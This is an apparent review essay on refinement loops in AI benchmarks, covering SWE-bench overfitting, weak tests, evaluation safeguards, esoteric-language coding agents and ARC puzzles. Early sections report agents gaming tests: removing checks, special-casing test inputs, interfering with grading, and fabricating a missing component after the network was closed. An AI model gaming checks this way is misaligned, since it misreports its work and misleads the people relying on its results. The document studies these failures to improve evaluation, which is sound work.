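An agent may also write code that passes the visible tests without solving the task, like the median function with a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. In CAISI's logs, o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks from the code or adding logic for particular test cases. Some agents even interfere with the grading.

Refinement can increase this overfitting because the agent revises each patch to pass the tests it failed. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) applied a refinement loop to 220 patches that had failed model-written tests. After refinement, 22 of them passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the benchmark's hidden tests, so at most eight were real repairs.

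A loop can even make the work worse while raising the score on visible cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to improve other agents using a set of visible cases. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that used keywords to recognise the kinds of task in those cases. Scores on the visible cases rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points respectively, while scores on held-out cases fell by about 15 points for both.

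The problem may grow with the size of the project. *SpecBench* (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning the agent earns a high score without doing what the user wanted. But the visible tests check features one at a time and the held-out tests combine them, so some of the gap may come from honest mistakes in making the features work together.

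Visible tests also contain legitimate information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project. Keeping the tests from earlier requests in the project raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. These tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features, as tests do in ordinary work, but they also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

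### When the tests accept wrong answers

Weak tests distort the results of repeated attempts even if the agent never tries to exploit them. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but still passing the tests. The harness stops at the first attempt that passes. Each attempt has a 3% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. But only one passing attempt in three is correct, so the harness solves about 32% of the tasks. With perfect tests, 100 attempts would solve about 63%, because the harness would not stop at wrong answers.

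Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then after N independent attempts

share really solved = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a/s, which is one third in the example. More attempts cannot raise it further.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows with the number of attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct attempt, and half are very hard, with a 0.1% chance. On both kinds of task, 2% of attempts are wrong but accepted. After one attempt, 93% of the accepted answers are correct. After 100 attempts, only 53% are correct, because most of the later acceptances come from the hard tasks.

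Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit on HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then checked them with much larger sets of tests. Among the selected programs, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero.

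Iyengar's more recent measurements seem to show the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

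These calculations assume independent attempts. Refinement may do worse, because it can increase overfitting.

Hidden tests can also be weak. When engineers reviewed SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for the revised version, Dan and colleagues classed insufficient tests as the main defect in 34 of them and removed 33. A patch that passes even a good set of tests may still fall short of what programmers expect. METR found this by asking project maintainers to review agents' patches (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

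### Safeguards and what they cost

Evaluators can close most of these routes, but nearly every restriction also removes something that programmers use in ordinary work.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Fitting code to the grading tests | Programmers can usually read a project's tests or ask what they require |
| Replies limited to a total score | Revealing expected answers in feedback | Detailed error messages are a normal part of debugging |
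| A cap on submissions | Working out the answer from many scores | Programmers can rerun their tests as often as they like |
| A closed network | Looking up the fix | Programmers read documentation and install packages |
| A cleaned repository | Reading later versions of the code | Older history can explain why the code looks as it does |
| Inspection of logs | Counting successes that came from leaks | None for the agent, but reviewers need time and miss some cases |

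Limiting feedback can weaken the iterative refinement under study. In the overfitting study, telling the model only whether its patch had passed reduced overfitting, but slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests. Hidden tests can also contain unstated requirements, and engineers had to repair or remove 141 tasks in the revised SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

The right network policy depends on the task. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software. It now runs programming tests offline, but allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests. Closing the network can break the grading. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found five SWE-bench Pro tasks on which even the gold patch failed when the grader had no network access. Dan and colleagues therefore close the network only while the agent works and reopen it for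 grading.

When Dan and colleagues closed the network in their tests, a few agents cheated in a new way. They could not download a missing software component, so they fabricated one, and their work then passed in the environment they had altered. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it, which excludes changes made outside the patch. Fabrications inside the patch can still get through, so they also inspect the patches and logs.

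Log inspection works better when the reviewer knows the intended solution. CAISI gives its reviewing models that solution, combines the judgements of several models and has people confirm the cases they find. Log inspection still misses some leaks. In the medical study, an automatic check found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified on one benchmark. Developers can also remove sources of leaks before inspecting the logs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used could leak solutions through version histories or web search. The developers removed the histories, then had a model and human reviewers check the logs, and found no significant cheating in their own runs.

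Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised SWE-bench Pro with a closed network, cleaned histories and repaired tasks. The best agents therefore do not need to look up fixes during the run to score highly on this benchmark. But the fixes were public before the models' release, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, and restricting the harness cannot remove a fix that a model remembers from training.

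## Can agents succeed by refinement in programming languages they barely know?

The strongest agents can, although they do much of the work in a language they know well. In a June 2026 study of four obscure programming languages, the best agent solved 319 of 320 problems, often by writing Python programs that generated code in those languages.

Testing agents in rarely used programming languages is another way to control for recall. A disguised repository still contains Python, which makes up a large part of any code model's training data. A model has seen few programs in a rarely used language, so it has little to recall.

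### Ordinary problems in scarce languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 ordinary programming problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as experiments or jokes. The problems come in four levels of 20, from adding two integers to multiplying matrices. Leading models solved all of them in Python. Going by topic labels on GitHub, Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public projects as each of these languages:

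- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can move through them in four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the dialogue does the arithmetic.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.

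This Befunge-98 program prints "Hello World!":

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The part in quotation marks puts the characters on a stack, with the H on top. Moving right, `:` copies the top character, `#` skips the comma, and `_` sends execution back to the left if there is a character to print. On the way back, `,` prints the character, `#` skips the colon, and `>` turns execution right again. When the stack is empty, `_` lets execution continue to `@`, which ends the program.

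Sharma and Chopra first tested models without tools. Each model received a guide to the language and a problem, and had to return a program. In the refinement condition, for up to five rounds, the harness ran the program on the six tests used for grading and showed the model each input, the expected and actual output, and any error message. The figures below are from the first version of the paper, from March 2026, and show the percentage of problems GPT-5.2 solved.

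| Language | One-shot | One-shot, with three solved examples | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 11.2% score was the highest of any model in any language, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level. Adding a second model to explain the failures in words doubled the number of model calls but brought no measurable benefit. Even the small gain from solved examples may come partly from copying, because the revised paper lists the examples as problems from the benchmark itself. Up to three of GPT-5.2's seven Befunge-98 successes with the examples could be copies.

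More attempts would probably not have helped much. In the revised paper, no model solved any problem in three of the five languages, even with eight fresh attempts at each problem. Feedback should help most when fresh attempts fail, but it added little, even though it showed the models the tests used for grading.

These results do not establish the *EsoLang-Bench* website's conclusion that models generate code by relying on memorised training data rather than on genuine reasoning about programs. A model could need a lot of practice in a language before it can write new programs in it, without having memorised the answers to particular Python problems.

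### How the agent study differed

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six coding agents. These are the percentages solved in each language:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
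| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

"Xhigh" is GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting. The settings listed for Kimi K2.5 refer to a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so that row may describe an older system. No agent's count in any language varied by more than two problems across three separate sessions.

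It would be easy to credit the rise from 11.2% to 99.7% to feedback, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Tests without tools | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that receives a prompt and returns text | A coding agent with a shell and file editing |
| Models | GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models | GPT, Claude and Kimi models |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
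| Permitted work | Only a program in the target language | Any files, including scripts that produce the program |
| Memory between problems | None | Files persist through all 80 problems |
| Tries | A first program and up to five revisions | Unlimited local runs and up to three graded submissions |
| Test inputs | The harness supplies the graded tests | The agent has to invent its own |
| Feedback from graded tests | Inputs, expected and actual outputs, errors | Verdicts only |
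| Language guide | About 80 to 140 lines, with example programs | A reference card with common patterns and mistakes |
| Instructions | Return only the program | Test thoroughly, and do not move on with submissions left |
| Token limit | 32,000 per answer | 32,000 per turn, with no stated limit on turns |
| Limit on each program | 10 seconds | 10 million steps |
| Randomness | Fixed by the researchers | Each harness's default |
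| Reported score | Average of three runs | First of three sessions |

Most of these changes favour the agents, but the graded tests gave them less informative feedback. The agents learned only whether their submissions had passed, and had to work out which inputs, such as negative numbers or an empty line, might break a program.

The models may also differ. The revised version of the first paper lists GPT-5.4 xhigh among its models, which would allow a direct comparison with the agent study. But its best score is the same as in the March version, and its results from two statistical tests are identical to three decimal places. New runs with other models would be unlikely to reproduce all of these figures, so they may still come from the older models.

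In a small experiment in the first paper, Sharma and Chopra also tested two early agents that could run their programs and revise them, which helps to separate the effect of tools from the other changes. OpenAI's Codex, using a version of GPT-5.2, solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 10. Each solved seven in Befunge-98. In the later study, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 64 in each language. Access to an interpreter was not enough for the earlier models to match those scores, at least under the earlier rules.

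Codex's attempts to add two integers in Brainfuck show how a refinement loop can fail. Given "5 7", Codex's first program printed a semicolon instead of 12. The second was meant to handle longer numbers but failed. Later versions printed fixed answers such as "12" or "0".

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

Adding two integers is hard in Brainfuck. Each memory cell holds only a value from 0 to 255, and a program reads "12" as the two characters "1" and "2". The program has to convert the characters to digits, carry from one column to the next, handle minus signs and convert the result back into characters. The language also has no variable names, so the program has to reach each value by moving a counted number of cells left or right.

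The strongest agents avoided most of this counting by metaprogramming, which here means writing a program in a familiar language that outputs a program in the target language. A simple Python function illustrates the idea:

```python
def add(src, dst):
    gap = src - dst
    return "[-" + "<" * gap + "+" + ">" * gap + "]"
```

Suppose the data pointer is at cell 3. `add(3, 0)` returns `[-<<<+>>>]`, which repeatedly subtracts one from cell 3, moves three cells left, adds one to cell 0 and moves back, until cell 3 is zero. The agent can write `add(3, 0)` wherever it needs this addition. If the addition has a bug, the agent corrects the function once and regenerates the whole program.

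Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its 1,884-character handwritten program for adding two integers failed. The model then wrote a Python library that tracked the current position, assigned cells to variables, and handled decimal digits and signs. It used this library to generate a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and kept using the library for later problems.

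The library itself was developed through refinement. In another recorded session, Opus 4.6 immediately wrote a Python generator for the same problem, but the generator's output passed only two of the six tests. Opus attributed the failures to numbers too large for one cell and missing support for negative numbers. It then rewrote the generator to store each number as separate decimal digits with a sign, rather than editing the faulty Brainfuck code directly.

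Sharma and colleagues tested how much the strategy mattered by forbidding it. They also had the two strongest agents write their generators in other familiar languages. The figures are the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | Brainfuck written directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

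Without generators, the agents succeeded less than half as often. They also did much worse in Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 did almost equally well with all three generator languages, so the benefit did not depend on Python.

The loss of generators may explain only part of the drop, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the shell. That also stopped agents from using scripts for other purposes, such as running a program on dozens of inputs at once or calculating the expected answers. A fairer test would leave the shell in place and reject only generated code.

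The scores under the ban are also higher than any in the first paper. Only 20 of the 80 problems are at the easiest level, so the agents must have solved at least seven to nine harder ones in handwritten Brainfuck, and no earlier system had solved any of those. The newer agents could therefore work directly in a scarce language to some extent, and using generators more than doubled their scores.

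### Advice, helper code and more runs

Weaker agents might fail because they do not think of writing a generator or because they cannot build one that works. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable parts and fix the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received helper code from the strong agents' sessions, but no solved problems. The figures are problems solved out of 80.

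| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone changed little. The advice wrongly told the agents they had one graded submission instead of three, which may have held them back slightly. But the agents with helper code received the same advice.

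With helper code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck. The researchers conclude that the middling agents lacked working code more than they lacked the idea. But the Brainfuck helpers supplied much of the solution, because they could already do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, the tasks behind most of the earlier agents' failures on easy problems. Sonnet 4.6 still had to combine these parts into programs, which Haiku 4.5 mostly could not do.

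The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because the helper code for that language was a simulator and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs through the harness. Perhaps a simulator in an ordinary Python file made it easier to run many tests or follow a program step by step.

Extra feedback from running programs helped only where an agent could already make progress. Sharma and colleagues also tested the agents with limits of 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per problem. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, where it solved only 12 problems even with unlimited runs. Haiku 4.5 solved about four in each language, whatever the limit.

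The limit may not have restricted every agent equally, because it applied to the supplied interpreter. The helper code suggests that Opus 4.6 wrote its own Befunge-98 simulator, which would have let it test programs without using its allowance. In a stricter experiment that allowed three local runs and one graded submission, every agent did worse than under the normal rules.

Agents often failed despite receiving plenty of feedback. In these sessions, the agent repeatedly edited the target code, tried one example and submitted before it had a reliable way to read and print numbers. This pattern resembles the anchoring that Verma found in small models. Producing more output also did not explain why some agents did better. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6.

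None of these experiments gave the agents an equal budget of fresh attempts, so the exact share of the gain that came from revision is unknown. But repeated attempts alone probably don't explain most of the gain, since eight fresh attempts achieved little in the first paper.

### Scarce languages or hard languages?

Sharma and Chopra argue that the shortage of training data, and not just the language's difficulty, explains why models score close to zero in Brainfuck. They point out that models have solved problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new mathematical discoveries. They add that models still do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust.

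Neither comparison settles the question. An Olympiad proof requires insight, while a Brainfuck program requires error-free bookkeeping over thousands of characters. Rust has names, functions and integers, which Brainfuck lacks. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the supplied guides, so those problems are solvable. But the paper has no data on how often other programmers would succeed or how long they would take.

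The agent study gives some reason to think that a language's difficulty matters a great deal. In a large collection of public code, Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Befunge-98 or Whitespace file for every million, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million. Brainfuck should have been the easiest of the four if scarcity alone decided the scores, but it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. All six did best in Whitespace, which, unlike Brainfuck, has built-in commands for reading and printing whole numbers.

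The Whitespace results also show how much the required answer format can lower a score. Without tools, no model solved any of the Whitespace problems. Models added visible text, such as an introduction or formatting marks, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. With a shell, even Haiku 4.5 solved 65 of 80, although it solved no more than six in any other language. A script can write invisible characters reliably, so part of this improvement probably came from using a script to produce the file rather than from learning the language.

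In a web summary of the study, Sharma and colleagues list Whitespace among the languages in which the agents solved problems without a generator. But according to the full paper, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line Python tool to generate Whitespace code before it attempted the first problem.

### What the agents already knew

Programs in these languages are scarce, so an agent is unlikely to have remembered whole solutions. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out in February and early March 2026, at about the time the benchmark appeared, so their training data probably did not include its problems. A 24,500-character Brainfuck program whose cells were laid out by the agent's own library is also unlikely to be a copy of anything online. The graded tests are in a public dataset, but they would not have given the agent a program. The study's rules also forbade web searches, although a rule is weaker protection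 than a closed network.

The agents had plenty of other relevant knowledge. The languages are more than 20 years old and have public documentation. The prompt also summarized each language's commands, common patterns and typical mistakes. The problems are standard exercises, such as sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor, and leading models could already solve them all in Python. A model's training data may also have included programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were entirely new to the agents.

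The study therefore controls for recall of finished programs much better than for recall of algorithms or of ways to build a code generator. The agents already knew how to add numbers and how to organise a Python library. Refinement helped them apply this knowledge to a language they barely knew, because running the generated code showed them where they had misunderstood the language.

The scores are also harder to interpret because files persist between problems. When Opus 4.6 had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, it reused its earlier work on multiplication and greatest common divisors. This is memory from the session rather than from training, and human programmers also reuse their own code. But it means the 80 problems are not 80 separate tests of learning. One working library for decimal numbers can make dozens of them solvable, and without it an agent fails them all.

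That may be one reason why the agents' averages differ by 88 points here, while their SWE-bench Verified scores differ by less than 7. Greater recall of the older benchmark could also have narrowed the differences there. Running each problem in an empty workspace would show how much of the wider spread comes from reuse.

Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it appears in a model's training data, while keeping its complexity the same. This would separate the effect of scarce training data from that of the language's difficulty. An agent with a shell could still write Python programs that generate code in the new language, though, so researchers would need to test it both with and without such generators.

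## What have the ARC puzzles shown about refinement and prior knowledge?

Refinement loops have greatly raised scores on the ARC puzzles, both for large language models and for tiny networks not trained on any text. Familiarity with the puzzles may also explain part of the language models' success, but nobody has measured how much. The newest ARC benchmark, a set of games without instructions, gives good evidence that an agent can learn within a task if it can keep what it has worked out.

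### Puzzles designed to be new

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. A puzzle typically has three worked examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The solver gets two guesses. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models receive as the digits 0 to 9.

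Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns rather than how much it already knows, so people wrote every puzzle by hand and gave each its own rule. The puzzles require only ideas that most children have by age four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, has never published 240 of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It uses 120 "semi-private" puzzles to test commercial models on their developers' servers and 120 fully private puzzles for offline contests.

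### Proposing a rule and revising it

Chollet and colleagues describe two evolutionary systems, by J. Berman and E. Pang, that search for each puzzle's rule. Each system generates many candidate rules, tries them on the worked examples and uses the errors to write better candidates, repeating this until one reproduces every example. Berman's system writes its rules in ordinary language, while Pang's writes them in Python and builds a library of reusable functions.

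A puzzle with one-row grids shows how this works:

```
Example 1:   0 0 3  →  3 0 0
Example 2:   0 5 7  →  7 5 0
Test:        2 0 4  →  ?
```

The first candidate might be "slide the coloured cells to the left". It fits example 1 but gives `5 7 0` for example 2. The system might then try "sort the numbers from largest to smallest", which fits both examples and gives `4 2 0` for the test. But if the intended rule is "reverse the row", which also fits both examples, the answer is `4 0 2`. Passing every visible check therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. Here the solver could use its two guesses to submit both answers.

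The feedback in this loop gives the solver no new information, because the worked examples are already in the prompt. Any gain on ARC therefore has to come from making more attempts and checking them. In *Seq@K*, some of the gain may instead have come from failed tests that revealed missing requirements.

The company Poetiq built a refinement harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, enough to pay for 38 ordinary runs. Chollet and colleagues did not test selecting among 38 fresh attempts using the worked examples, so how much of the gain came from revision is unknown. The harness did not depend on one company's model. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle, while Opus 4.5 alone had scored 37.6% at $2.20 (ARC Prize, 2025).

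### Solvers that have read nothing

Some ARC solvers have no pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, so they cannot recall a puzzle from a website or discussion. This makes them a useful control for prior knowledge.

CompressARC refines the neural network itself, which has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and starts from random values for every puzzle. It spends about 20 minutes adjusting them to find the shortest description of that puzzle, on the principle that a compact description is likely to capture the rule. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

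The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters, starts with a provisional output grid and a working memory, and revises both in rounds. In each round, it updates the memory several times, using the input, the current grid and the memory's previous contents, then uses the updated memory to revise the grid. With up to 16 rounds, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore company Sapient. HRM's developers reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and attributed it to a brain-inspired design that pairs a slow module with a fast one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also describes ablation tests, which removed or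 changed HRM's parts one at a time.

Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size lowered the score by only about five points. The refinement loop mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.

Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than one limited to a single round throughout. Extra rounds when answering added less. HRM's result is therefore weak evidence that a model gains much by revising a finished answer, although it shows that training a model to revise can improve its first answers.

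These solvers also used more puzzle data than "no pretraining" may suggest. Chollet and colleagues describe all three as learning only from the puzzle at hand, but that is true only of CompressARC. HRM trained on altered copies of 960 puzzles:

- 400 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set
- 160 from ConceptARC, a related benchmark
- the worked examples, but not the test answers, of the 400 evaluation puzzles

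HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the evaluation puzzles. The network never saw the answers it had to produce, although ARC Prize describes this as memorising solutions to specific tasks. During training, HRM stored each puzzle's rule in its parameters. When answering, it received only an input grid and a code identifying the puzzle, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training.

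TRM belongs to the same family. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, from scratch on the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' worked examples. Vakde compares it only with models trained in a similar way, including TRM and HRM. The transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM, so TRM's repeated revision may not be essential to its score.

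A refinement loop can also solve some puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used evolutionary search to find short programs that explain each puzzle. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It learned nothing from the internet, but some of its knowledge came from its designers, who built in detectors for basic patterns.

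These results show that a system can solve some ARC puzzles with very little prior knowledge. They do not explain why Gemini 3 Pro did so much better on ARC-AGI-2, since it differs from the small networks in size, general knowledge, programming skill and possibly practice on ARC puzzles. The gap has also narrowed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

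### The case for knowledge overfitting

Keeping puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers, but Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can still overfit to ARC if it has practised on enough similar puzzles. A developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the training data might cover the possible rules so densely that a private puzzle would require little new thinking. This would resemble the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues produced with MuSR.

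The evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC's public displays use those colours for those digits. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, and the model recognised the format.

A model can learn ARC's colour codes without dense practice on its rules, because the codes appear wherever people publish ARC puzzles or software. Chollet and colleagues believe that overfitting helps models solve ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot say how much it helps or whether developers intended it. Assigning different digits to the colours would hide one familiar cue, but models would still benefit from having practised similar rules. This makes it hard to measure the effect of overfitting by disguising the puzzles.

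### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to learn from the effects of its actions. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they also made the 110 private games deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public set would help less.

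The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with h / a capped at 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An agent that finished only the first level of every such game, using twice the baseline number of actions, would score 1.7%.

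The leading models of spring 2026 did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs and found that prior knowledge sometimes did harm. The models mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules from those games. They also failed to learn from success. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered.

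The low scores were partly due to the official harness, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

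Other harnesses add a method for learning the rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, revise it and use it to plan. This loop refines a model of the game instead of an answer. The harness scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. But harness designers can study the public games, and this harness used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

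A harness that works on one game can fail completely on another. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents this as evidence that such harnesses do not transfer to unseen games. But neither game was among the three that the harness designers had worked with, so the gain on the first suggests that harnesses can transfer, though unreliably.

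### What GPT-6 Astra gained by remembering

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between actions and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

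| Reasoning effort | Score with self-chosen notes | Score with preserved state | Cost with self-chosen notes | Cost with preserved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

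The runs differed in how much of its earlier work the agent could use when it chose its next action. The model and the games were the same, so knowledge from training cannot explain the difference in results. A larger budget cannot explain it either, because the runs with preserved state cost less at every setting.

Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when it should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of the game may therefore have mattered at least as much as preserved reasoning. This could also explain why, with the standard harness, Astra did better at "none" than at "low". Without hidden reasoning, it may have done more of its working in the visible reply, which that harness keeps.

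*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the higher score. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, on easier games, even with its reasoning preserved and old material condensed. The Provider Adapter let Astra use an ability that the standard harness had partly hidden, and contains no strategies for the games.

### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, without instructions or a second attempt. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With preserved state and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

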